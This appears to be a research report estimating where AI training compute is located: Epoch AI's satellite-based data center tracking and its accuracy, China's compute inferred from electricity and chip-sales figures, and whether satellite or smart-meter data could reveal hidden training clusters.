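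A Federation of American Scientists report examined xAI's first Colossus site and a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database and used its cooling estimates for Colossus, so that case isn't an independent check. The Ajman case better shows what images can add. The developer, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the building's "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The report acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase.

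Satellite images worked well in that case because the location was already public. The Federation considers them poorly suited to finding unknown data centers because the buildings can look too generic. A larger search suggests that satellite images can be used to find big facilities, at least in the United States. *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a Harvard-led team used them to identify 403 hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that cloud companies use. But that count covers all kinds of computing and doesn't show which data centers contain AI chips.

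### Which site reached 1 GW first?

Several sites have a claim, depending on what counts as a site, as capacity and as operating:

| Definition | Leading candidate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's announcement | Colossus 2 | January 2026 |
| All computing across several linked campuses | Google's campuses around Columbus, Ohio | By January 2026 |
| Facility power at one AI site | Amazon's New Carlisle | March 2026 |
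| IT power at one AI site | New Carlisle or Colossus 2 | By November 2026 |

Elon Musk's announcement about Colossus 2 is the weakest of these claims. The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling. Musk may have been describing the planned size.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI disagree mainly about what counts as one site. SemiAnalysis combines campuses that can share a training run, so in January 2026 it ranked Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus first and second, and New Carlisle fourth. It estimated that the Columbus cluster had over 1 GW of computing, only about 500 MW of it for AI. Epoch AI normally groups buildings less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. Google's sites around Omaha are farther apart than that, so Epoch AI counts them separately.

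New Carlisle reaches 1 GW seven months earlier if the threshold is measured in facility power rather than IT power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives 910 MW of IT power on March 23, 2026 and 1,037 MW on October 19. At the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI usually uses for Amazon, the March figure is equivalent to 1.09 GW of facility power. Epoch AI defines its 1 GW milestone as facility power, but Data Center Richness described it as IT power.

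Epoch AI estimated both dates from construction progress, not from observing working computers. For the March date, it used the progress of earlier buildings to estimate how long these would take. For the October date, it assumed that a building starts operating five months after its roof is complete, then added four months because the cooling equipment was unfinished. Colossus 2 was first by that definition if it passed 1 GW of IT power before October 19, but Epoch AI's published totals don't show when the extra 300 MW started up.

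### What share of AI compute the databases cover

Nobody can count the chips at a site that nobody has found, but chip sales include them. Epoch AI therefore estimates its coverage as

coverage = compute at the tracked sites ÷ compute of all AI chips delivered

Epoch AI's total for global AI compute includes chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The total comes from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

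| Date | Sites | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | About 15% |
| March 31, 2026 | – | 26% |
| September 16, 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | About 99 | 46% |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* shows the calculation for March, when the tracked sites had 5.2 million H100e out of a total of 20.2 million. The 90% interval for the tracked share in December is 30 to 79%. Across that range, the combined compute of the untracked sites goes from more than twice that of the tracked sites to only about a quarter of it.

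Both the numerator and the denominator of the coverage estimate can be wrong. The total omits chips from other manufacturers, which makes coverage look too high. Any warehoused or retired chips counted in the total would make coverage look too low. The numerator and denominator also share some evidence, because Epoch AI uses chip ownership data to guess what is in a building and uses its building estimates to work out what some companies own. Epoch AI leaves out the dependent parts to avoid circular reasoning, but an error in a shared assumption, such as chip efficiency, could still affect both.

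The 2025 dataset had five times as many entries but covered far less compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate its coverage at 10 to 20%. They relied on public reports, and Google rarely announces where it installs its chips. Satellite images don't depend on announcements, and more of the world's compute is now in a few enormous sites.

Coverage was much better for the clusters behind famous models. The 2025 dataset included about half of the clusters used for the 25 largest known training runs. That is encouraging for studying frontier AI, but the comparison is partly circular, since a developer that publicizes its model is also more likely to publicize its cluster.

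### Small sites, foreign sites and missing permits

Epoch AI lists US data centers with roughly 100 MW or more of planned IT power, and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The 403 sites in the Harvard-led study used 82 terawatt-hours in a year, an average of about 23 MW each. Many data centers that count as hyperscale are therefore probably too small for Epoch AI's list, even though some could hold thousands of AI chips.

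Most of the sites on Epoch AI's list are in the United States, including 15 in Texas. Epoch uses a lower size limit abroad to balance the list, so site counts are a poor measure of each country's compute. In September, only three of the 86 sites were Chinese. Globaïa's *The Build-out* attributes this to what open sources can verify rather than to where companies are building. Individual Chinese sites can still be informative. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the compute of one of China's largest sites.

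Epoch AI can see finished cooling equipment almost anywhere, but without public filings such as permits it has little evidence of how large a site will become. It also lists a planned site only once construction is under way. Most of the database's projections therefore reach only two or three years ahead, and a list of planned sites will favor places that publish their permits online.

### Who uses the chips

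A building's owner is usually easier to identify than its user. Epoch AI labels its attributions as confident, likely or speculative. It lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

A data center can change tenants without any sign of it in satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic rented all of the site's compute in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* reports that an image from June 15 showed no major changes to the data center since February, apart from some new solar panels beside it. Someone relying on the images would have attributed the site's 340 MW to the wrong developer.

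Colossus 2's listed users are Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and the coding company Cursor, but the listing doesn't show how they divide the chips. Knowing who uses a site also doesn't show whether its chips are used for training. Semafor reports that most of the chips in Project Rainier, the group of Amazon sites that includes New Carlisle, run inference for Anthropic. Anthropic uses some of them for training in the evening and pauses those runs during the day, when customers need more computing.

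### How past forecasts turned out

In November 2025 Epoch AI predicted that five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026. The table compares those predictions with Epoch's later estimates of IT power, converted to facility power using its standard peak PUE values (1.43 for Abilene).

| Site | Predicted month | Later estimate of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 1.09 GW in late March |
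| Colossus 2 | February | 0.69 GW in April, 1.32 GW in June |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (now Fairwater Atlanta) | March | 0.76 to 0.89 GW in late November |
| Meta Prometheus | May | 0.81 to 0.95 GW in late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July | 0.88 GW in September, 1.18 GW in November |

Three of the five passed the mark, all about two to four months late. The other two apparently still hadn't passed it by the end of November, although Epoch AI had called Fayetteville a borderline case from the start. Epoch AI had also expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in March 2026 and the whole site by September 2027. The site opened in June, and Epoch AI now expects it to be complete in the second quarter of 2028. All of these forecasts were too early, so it would be sensible to add a few months to Epoch AI's current dates.

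Epoch AI's forecasts of size have been more accurate. It predicted that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and its estimate in late November was 1.475 million. This only partly confirms the forecast, because Epoch AI made both estimates.

Company disclosures provide a stronger test. In November 2025, 404 Media quoted Epoch AI's estimate that 110,000 GB200s were running at Colossus 2, the same number that SpaceX later gave investors. But Epoch AI had based its estimate partly on Musk's posts, so the match is only weak evidence that the satellite method is accurate. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running at New Carlisle. Epoch AI's estimate for the buildings then open was 300,000 H100e, equivalent to about 455,000 Trainium2 chips, which is within 10% of Amazon's figure.

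Epoch AI revises its figures for past dates, so anyone measuring its accuracy needs saved copies of its earlier pages. Its page for Colossus 2 now gives 239 MW of IT power for January 2026, while news reports that month cited its figure of 350 MW of cooling. The two figures may both be right, since SpaceX could have installed the cooling before the chips.

### What the data can establish

The list is good evidence of which sites are among the largest, because a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build by Epoch AI's estimate, and a project that expensive is difficult to keep out of the news. The exact order is much less reliable, because Epoch AI's figures are typically within a factor of 1.4 of the truth and many neighbors in the ranking are closer together than that. In mid-November, Prometheus was not in Epoch AI's top five, and the fifth-largest site had 473 MW. By the end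 of the month, Prometheus was fourth with 676 MW.

Growth is easier to establish because it has been so fast. The known site with the most compute had 139 MW of IT power in September 2024 (Colossus 1) and 1,246 MW in November 2026 (Colossus 2), a ninefold increase. Even if both estimates were wrong by a factor of 1.4 in opposite directions, the true increase would be at least 4.6-fold.

Estimating national shares from a partial dataset requires assuming that the dataset is representative. If it covers a share c of all compute, and a country has a share s of what it covers, the country's true share could be anywhere from c × s to c × s + (1 − c). Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the compute in their dataset and China 15%. If the dataset covers 15% of all compute, the true US share could in theory be anything from 11 to 96%. They believe that their sample is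 broadly representative, which would make the US lead very large. That is plausible, but the data are too limited to distinguish a US share of 65% from one of 75%.

The list can't rule out other large clusters. If the untracked chips use as much power per unit of compute as the tracked ones, 46% coverage implies another 18 GW of IT power, or between 4 and 37 GW over the full interval. Even 4 GW would be enough for about 40 undiscovered sites of 100 MW each. Most of the untracked capacity is probably in ordinary commercial data centers that Epoch AI hasn't studied yet, but the coverage estimate gives no way to distinguish them from deliberately hidden sites.

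## What do electricity and data-center statistics say about China's training compute?

Epoch AI's September list includes three Chinese sites, far too few to represent the country. Chinese agencies publish national totals for electricity, racks and computing capacity, which should include sites that no outside tracker has found. None of these totals measures training compute, and each covers a different set of computers.

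### The official figures

Chinese agencies call AI computing "intelligent computing" and give its capacity in EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

| Figure | Issuing body | Date | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by "internet data services" | National Energy Administration | January–October 2026 | 89.2 terawatt-hours (TWh), up 40.8% |
| Standard racks | National Data Administration | End of 2025 | 13.73 million |
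| Intelligent computing | National Data Administration | End of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS |
| Intelligent computing | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | End of June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS |

Internet data services, one industry category in China's electricity statistics, used about 1% of the country's electricity, according to the monthly release from 国家能源局 (the National Energy Administration), *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). Data centers that belong to banks or telecom companies may count toward other industries.

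The rack count suggests that the electricity category for internet data services leaves out many data centers. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports 13.73 million standard racks, citing the data administration's annual review. A standard rack is an accounting unit of 2.5 kW, so the total is 34 GW of IT power. Internet data services averaged only 8.7 GW in the first ten months of 2025, including cooling. Empty racks seem a less likely explanation for the gap, because Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives an official utilization rate of 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide.

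A forecast from the China Electricity Council, an industry association, also seems to use a wider definition. According to 千龙网's *人工智能从“训练为主”转向“训练与推理并重* (2026), the council expects computing to use about 800 TWh in 2030, after growing by at least 100 TWh a year. That would put 2025 use at up to 300 TWh, about four times what internet data services probably used. The same report puts intelligent computing at 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July. That would be an increase of 265 EFLOPS in one month, compared with an average of about 100 a month over the previous six, so the July figure may not be comparable with the ministry's.

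The ministry's 2,185 EFLOPS is probably a 16-bit figure. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that it rose 177% in a year, which implies 789 EFLOPS in June 2025. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives 788 EFLOPS for that month and labels it 16-bit.

### Why the totals can't be read as training compute

At the H100's 16-bit peak, 2,185 EFLOPS equals 2.2 million H100e. If the ministry adds up data-sheet rates that assume sparsity, the true figure is half that, or a quarter if it also uses 8-bit rates for every chip. The possible range is therefore 0.55 to 2.2 million H100e, counting all the chips regardless of what they are used for.

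Comparing figures from different years can cause larger errors. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, measured at 32-bit precision. An Nvidia A100 does 16 times as many operations per second in its 16-bit matrix units as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Because the two figures measure different things, comparing the target with the 1,590 EFLOPS reported for the end of 2025 could misleadingly suggest that China had beaten it fivefold.

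The 71.4% utilization rate is also easy to misread. Xinhua doesn't define it, but it can't be the share of peak FLOP/s spent on useful arithmetic, since well-run training clusters achieve far less. Reading it that way and applying it to 2,185 EFLOPS for 100 days would give 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, enough for more than a hundred recent frontier training runs.

Even the correct total would include chips that serve customers, and it would combine many owners' clusters. According to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), 52 Chinese facilities have more than 10,000 accelerators each. A national platform can schedule work across separate facilities, but it controls only 110 EFLOPS, 7% of the total at the end of 2025.

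### A top-down estimate from electricity

Electricity use gives a separate estimate of the number of AI chips:

1. Internet data services used 9.9 TWh in October 2026. Over 744 hours, that is an average of 13.3 GW.
2. If AI accounts for 40%, it uses 5.3 GW.
3. The data administration reports an average PUE of 1.34 for very large sites, which leaves 4.0 GW for IT equipment.
4. If the equipment runs at 60% of its rated power on average, its rated total is 6.6 GW.
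5. At 400 H100e per megawatt, that is 2.6 million H100e.

No agency publishes the AI share, but growth in electricity use allows a rough estimate. 王 (2026), in *今年上半年全社会用电量同比增长5.3%*, reports that internet data services used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, close to the total for all of 2024. The average load in 2024 was therefore about 5.7 GW. If ordinary computing hasn't grown since then, new AI equipment accounts for 57% of October's load. Ordinary computing has surely grown somewhat, so 40% is a reasonable guess.

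The fourth step replaces the correction for rack occupancy, which is needed when an estimate starts from buildings. Empty racks use almost no electricity, so an estimate that starts from consumption already excludes them. It still has to allow for idle or lightly loaded chips, and even busy H100 servers averaged at most 76% of their rated power.

The last step depends on which chips China has. Alibaba's H20 site in Zhangbei has only 189 H100e per megawatt, while a site full of H100s would have about 690.

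| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of electricity | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Average PUE | 1.5 | 1.34 | 1.2 |
| Average load as a share of rated power | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| H100e per MW of IT power | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| H100e installed | 0.44 million | 2.6 million | 11.6 million |

Combining the errors as in the earlier 100 MW example gives a range of about 1 to 6 million H100e. This range doesn't account for AI sites outside the electricity category. If the category covers only half of the electricity that AI sites use, the central estimate doubles to 5.3 million.

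The growth figures are a partial check. The official capacity added between June 2025 and June 2026 equals 1.4 million H100e at 16 bits. It would draw an average of 2.4 GW, assuming the central PUE and load and the 476 H100e per megawatt of a recent Huawei site. October's load was 3.4 GW higher than a year earlier, so the two official series are at least compatible.

### Estimates from chip sales and smuggling

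Estimated chip sales give a similar total. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 and 0.38 H100e each, respectively, these chips add up to 0.92 million H100e.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025, close to the 805,000 in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Estimates for 2024 differ more. SemiAnalysis gives 507,000 chips, mostly 910Bs, while *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of 200,000 910Bs. Because the 910B is so slow, the difference amounts to only about 100,000 H100e.

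Imports are harder to convert to H100e because the mix of chips is uncertain. Blablová and Rahman estimate that China legally imported roughly one million Nvidia GPUs in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. The H800, another export version, has the H100's full peak rate, while the H20 has only 15% of it. These imports therefore amounted to between 0.15 million and 1 million H100e. Blablová and Rahman also think smugglers brought in tens of thousands of more powerful GPUs. Fifty thousand B200s would add 0.13 million H100e.

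The newsletter ChinaTalk has published two national estimates. One adds up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and computing rented from Western cloud companies, for a total of 2.7 million H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* starts instead from the work that China's AI companies need to do:

- Inference needs 237,000 H100e running continuously. At 55% utilization, that requires 431,000 installed.
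- Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
- If only 20% of all the chips China has bought are active at any moment, the total stock is 2.8 million. With 10 to 30% active, it is 5.6 to 1.9 million.

The demand estimate appears to count idle time twice, so the close match between 2.7 and 2.8 million is weaker evidence than it looks. The 558,000 chips already include idle ones, so dividing that number by the 20% active share inflates the total. Inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy, and training uses an estimated average of 34,000 over a year. Dividing their sum by 20% gives 1.4 million.

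| Estimate | H100e | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 to 6 million | Unknown AI share |
| Official capacity, June 2026 | 0.55 to 2.2 million | Unclear how agencies rate each chip |
| ChinaTalk, supply | 2.7 million | Includes computing outside China |
| ChinaTalk, demand | 2.8 million, or 1.4 million with idle time counted once | Depends on the assumed active share |

These estimates are consistent with a Chinese stock of 1.5 to 3 million H100e. Epoch AI put the world total at 20.2 million in March 2026, so China would have about 7 to 15% of it. Electricity is the least precise of the four methods, but it can rule out extreme claims. For example, at Horinger's efficiency and the central PUE and load, ten million H100e would draw about 17 GW on average, more than the whole category used in October.

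Training may use only a small share of this stock. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese developers together use 298 million H100e-hours a year for training and related research. DeepSeek disclosed using 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same FLOP per GPU-hour, the national total would be about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, less than the estimate for Grok 4 alone. ChinaTalk extrapolated its figure from V3 and added 50% for suspected underreporting, so the figure could easily be several times too low if the largest Chinese models have since grown much faster than assumed.

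### Horinger from the ground up

A single site avoids most of these problems of definition. Epoch AI published its detailed study of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, on November 6, 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates its expansion mainly from the cooling towers:

| Date | Evidence | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Fans turning on Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
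| March 5, 2026 | Vapor above Building 1 but not Building 4, which still has a crane over it | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 12, 2026 | Fans turning and cars parked at Building 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 18, 2026 | Fans turning on Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 22, 2026 (projected) | Local government filing on the completion of Building 2, plus three months | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 under construction | 351 MW | 141,000 |

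Moving fans show up as colored ghosts in the images, because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments.

Cottier and Bye's cooling model gives 286 MW of IT power for the four finished AI buildings. They left out the campus's North zone, whose near-identical buildings have far fewer cooling towers and probably house ordinary servers. Epoch AI then multiplied the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, to get about 216 MW. It applied the same percentage to Building 6, reducing a reported capacity of 100,000 accelerators to 76,000.

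The occupancy rate is a weak point because it describes a whole district rather than Huawei's AI halls. If the three buildings operating in August were full, they would have 224 MW and 107,000 H100e. At 50% occupancy, they would have 112 MW and 53,000 H100e. Both H100e estimates are well inside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Cottier and Bye estimate the chip count from Huawei's sales rather than from the site. Assuming four months between sale and installation, they get about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. That many 910Cs would be about 11% of all those sold by the end of March, which is plausible for a flagship site.

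Horinger has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, or 476 H100e per megawatt. Colossus 2, the most recent US comparison, has 1.475 million H100e on 1,246 MW according to Epoch AI's late-November figures, or 1,184 per megawatt. That is 2.5 times as much peak compute per megawatt as Horinger. Colossus 2 has seven times Horinger's power but 18 times its compute, up from 14 times when Cottier and Bye published their study. If we applied the Colossus 2 ratio to Horinger's power, we would estimate that Huawei has 201,000 H100e there instead of 81,000.

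Building 6 could widen the efficiency gap. It adds 37,000 H100e on 135 MW, or 274 per megawatt, even though it will use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. Unlike the 910C, these chips can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, so H100e measured at 8 bits may understate the improvement for training.

A single 16-bit training run using every chip at Horinger for 100 days would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 20% utilization and the earlier allowance for downtime. In theory, that is enough for a recent frontier run. However, the campus's servers are designed for both training and inference, and Cottier and Bye expect it to have many different users.

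People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) gives Inner Mongolia's computing capacity as 363 EFLOPS in August 2026. The chips at the Horinger campus have a 16-bit peak of about 80 EFLOPS, so this one campus would account for 22% of the region's total if both figures are right.

### Gigawatt projects

Announced capacity in China, as in the United States, far exceeds working capacity. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the energy company Envision opened an AI campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, on August 6, with a planned capacity of 2 GW. Only a fraction of the campus can have been running then. If the 2 GW is facility power, a full campus with Horinger's efficiency and a peak PUE of 1.4 would have about 680,000 H100e, almost twice the official computing capacity of all of Inner Mongolia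 that month.

The same caution applies to the gigawatt-scale projects that DeepSeek and Z.ai are reportedly planning. Global Times places DeepSeek's in Ulanqab too. Judging by the planned power of Building 6, filling a 1 GW site would take about 400,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the 950 suited to training. The site would have around 200,000 H100e, about a seventh of Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026 for all of its customers.

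DeepSeek reportedly plans to use its Huawei chips for inference, so even a full gigawatt would mostly measure how many customers the company could serve. Blablová and Rahman note that ByteDance and Tencent similarly planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half of them 950PRs, which Huawei designed for processing users' prompts.

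This division may not last. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If each uses as much power as the chips at Horinger, the cluster needed only about 75 MW of IT power. If the run succeeded, analysts can no longer assume that a site full of Chinese chips does only inference.

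### Are chips or electricity the limit?

In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China as the leader in energy and the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. How far China's cheap power can make up for its worse chips is disputed.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* argues that a country with plenty of electricity can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and reaches 300 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, almost twice as much as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. By the server-power figures given earlier, it draws about 540 kW, four times as much as the Nvidia rack.

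But the system also needs more than five times as many chips, and Huawei is short of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to total 880,000 H100e, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Huawei is using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Manufacturing is another problem. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of the advanced chips from SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC.

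The electricity statistics support the view that chips are a tighter limit than the national power supply. At about 1.6 kW each, the 1.5 million Ascends in a full year of Huawei's production would need 2.4 GW of IT power, or 3.2 GW with cooling and losses. China's average electrical load in 2026 has been about 1,230 GW, so these chips would add roughly a quarter of a percent. Individual sites can still have trouble getting power, which helps explain why companies build in Inner Mongolia.

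More chip imports would raise China's total compute far more than its electricity use. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same peak rate as the H100, so these chips could double China's stock of compute while using about half a percent of the country's electricity.

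CFR goes too far in claiming that Huawei couldn't reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips. By Epoch AI's figures for 2026, a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's output that year, though that increase is far larger than any Epoch AI considers likely this decade.

China's computing target for 2030 would also need much less electricity than is forecast for computing. The industry ministry's target of 9,800 EFLOPS equals 9.9 million H100e at 16 bits. At Horinger's efficiency and the same average PUE, that much computing would use at most 244 TWh a year, less than a third of the 800 TWh that the electricity council forecasts. Either the council expects ordinary computing to use most of the electricity, or the two bodies expect China to have very different amounts of AI computing.

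### Chinese computing abroad

All the electricity and capacity figures above describe equipment in China, but Chinese developers also rent computing from Western cloud companies. This adds to the compute they can train with and doesn't appear in any Chinese statistic. Conversely, some of the electricity used in China serves people elsewhere. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek serves many international users from hardware in China.

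The compute available to Chinese developers is therefore

compute in China − compute in China that others use + compute abroad that Chinese developers use

Analysts have no public totals for the last two terms. ChinaTalk's supply estimate of 2.7 million H100e includes its own guess for rented Western cloud computing, which is outside China. Comparing the full figure with Chinese electricity use would therefore make China's chips look more efficient than they are.

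The omission could matter more for training than its size suggests, because foreign data centers can have chips that China can't legally import. A hundred megawatts of IT power abroad could run about 48,000 B200s, or 120,000 H100e. A Chinese developer that rented them all would have 1.5 times as much compute as Horinger, but the electricity would appear in the host country's statistics.

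## Could a training cluster go unnoticed among other electrical loads?

National electricity totals include the consumption of undeclared clusters that run on grid power, but not their locations. To find one, an inspector has to distinguish it from many other customers that use electricity in much the same way.

### Loads that look alike

An AI cluster draws a lot of power for the size of its building, and its load is unusually flat because it runs day and night. Many other electricity customers have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses. They also cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, which could together draw 10,275 MW, and an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Parshall estimates that about fifty US industrial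 sites average 150 MW or more, even without counting data centers or cryptocurrency mines.

Because of the base-rate problem, the number of similar loads matters as much as the accuracy of the screening test. Suppose a country has one hidden 10 MW cluster and 1,000 honest customers with similar loads. A test that catches 95% of clusters and wrongly flags 5% of other customers would flag about 50 honest customers and probably the cluster. Any one flagged customer would then have only about a 2% chance of being the cluster.

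Inspectors could easily visit 50 sites, but smaller loads have far more lookalikes. Parshall tested a detector for the rhythm of training on recordings from real power lines, set to give about one false alarm per line per day. The United States has roughly 200,000 feeders, the local lines that leave substations, so the same setting would produce about six million false alarms a month.

### What shows at 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW

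Satellites avoid part of this problem because they show cooling equipment as well as buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what a cluster of each size would need with what ordinary US commercial buildings have:

| Cluster | Power | Typical cooling | How common it is on commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², but 3% of smaller ones |
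| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of buildings |

The 10 MW cluster would fit in about 2,000 m², and a row of cooling towers is unusual beside a building that small. The 1 MW cluster needs the same equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. The 100 kW cluster fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

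The argument is weaker for sites without cooling towers. Several of the largest AI data centers use air-cooled chillers, each of which handles about 1.7 MW at Colossus 2. A 10 MW site would need six chillers of that size, which is a lot for a small building but much less distinctive than a row of towers.

The conversion from megawatts to chips is also rough. Ten megawatts of IT power would run about 6,900 H100s, or enough Rubins to match the compute of 25,000 H100s. The detection limit is therefore better stated in megawatts. If it stays at 10 MW, the amount of compute a cluster can have without exceeding it will grow with each generation of chips.

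### The test behind the 10 MW figure

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW and might fail below that. Their main evidence is a 2025 test of software by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. The software found every data center in the test above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

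Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. Software that finds half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the software's detection limit could be well below 10 MW.

The perfect score for larger sites also needs some caution, because a method that finds all 30 of 30 sites could still have a true miss rate as high as about 10%. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the software's false-alarm rate, which determines how many ordinary buildings analysts would have to check. Any such test also has to use known data centers, which may be easier to recognize than ones their owners are trying to hide.

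Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis. They expect more effort could reveal smaller sites, and say intelligence agencies may already be able to find them. They are less optimistic about finding deliberately concealed sites, and conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. At 20% utilization and with the usual allowance for downtime, such a site could do between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The upper end is about three times the compute of a recent frontier training run.

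### Searching the grid for a separate meter

A government with access to its utilities' data can look for much smaller loads. Parshall's target is a cluster of 16 H100s, the registration limit in Rahman's simulation. The servers would draw about 16 kW, and cooling would bring the total to about 26 kW. That is 1/400 of 10 MW, but as much as 20 American households use.

If the cluster has its own meter, two simple measures narrow the search:

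- *Average load* is the energy used in a year divided by 8,760 hours. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW.
- *Load factor* is average load divided by peak load. A shop that averages 26 kW but peaks at 52 kW during opening hours has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical of a business. A cluster that runs around the clock would be close to 1.

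In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged 50 kW or more, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for all 943,000 buildings, about 7,000 would need a closer look. Because the sample had only six such buildings, the number could be from about 2,600 to 15,000. The sample is mostly university and public buildings, and factories would add more candidates.

The data needed to look for a training cluster among other electrical loads already exist. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, which can record energy use every 15 minutes or every hour. According to Parshall, the legal obstacles to collecting these readings are also lower for US businesses than for households.

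Utilities have found smaller loads this way. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 2,800 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, an average of 3.8 kW, according to filings in a lawsuit over the practice. Chelan County's utility in Washington State had identified 28 unauthorized cryptocurrency mines by March 2018, using methods that included watching for sustained jumps in electricity use. But in nearly all such cases, utilities had their own reasons to look, because someone was stealing power or running a business on a household account. They have no such reason to question a company that pays its commercial bill, so a regulator would have to order the search.

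A rise in energy use is a less reliable signal. Parshall simulated adding a 16-chip cluster to 804 real meters and flagged any meter whose monthly use rose by at least 20% for six months. The rule missed 17 to 26% of clusters on accounts whose own load was one to five times the cluster's. It also flagged 17 meters with no cluster added. The United States has about 1.2 million accounts that average at least 26 kW, so the same false-alarm rate would produce around 26,000 false leads. Better methods would probably make fewer errors, but nobody has measured their error rates on a real utility's customers.

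### Balancing supply against metered use

A cluster that bypasses its meter doesn't appear in any customer's readings. Utilities can find such loads with an energy balance, which compares the electricity entering part of the network with what the meters below that point record:

unmetered load = supply − sum of customer readings − losses in lines and transformers

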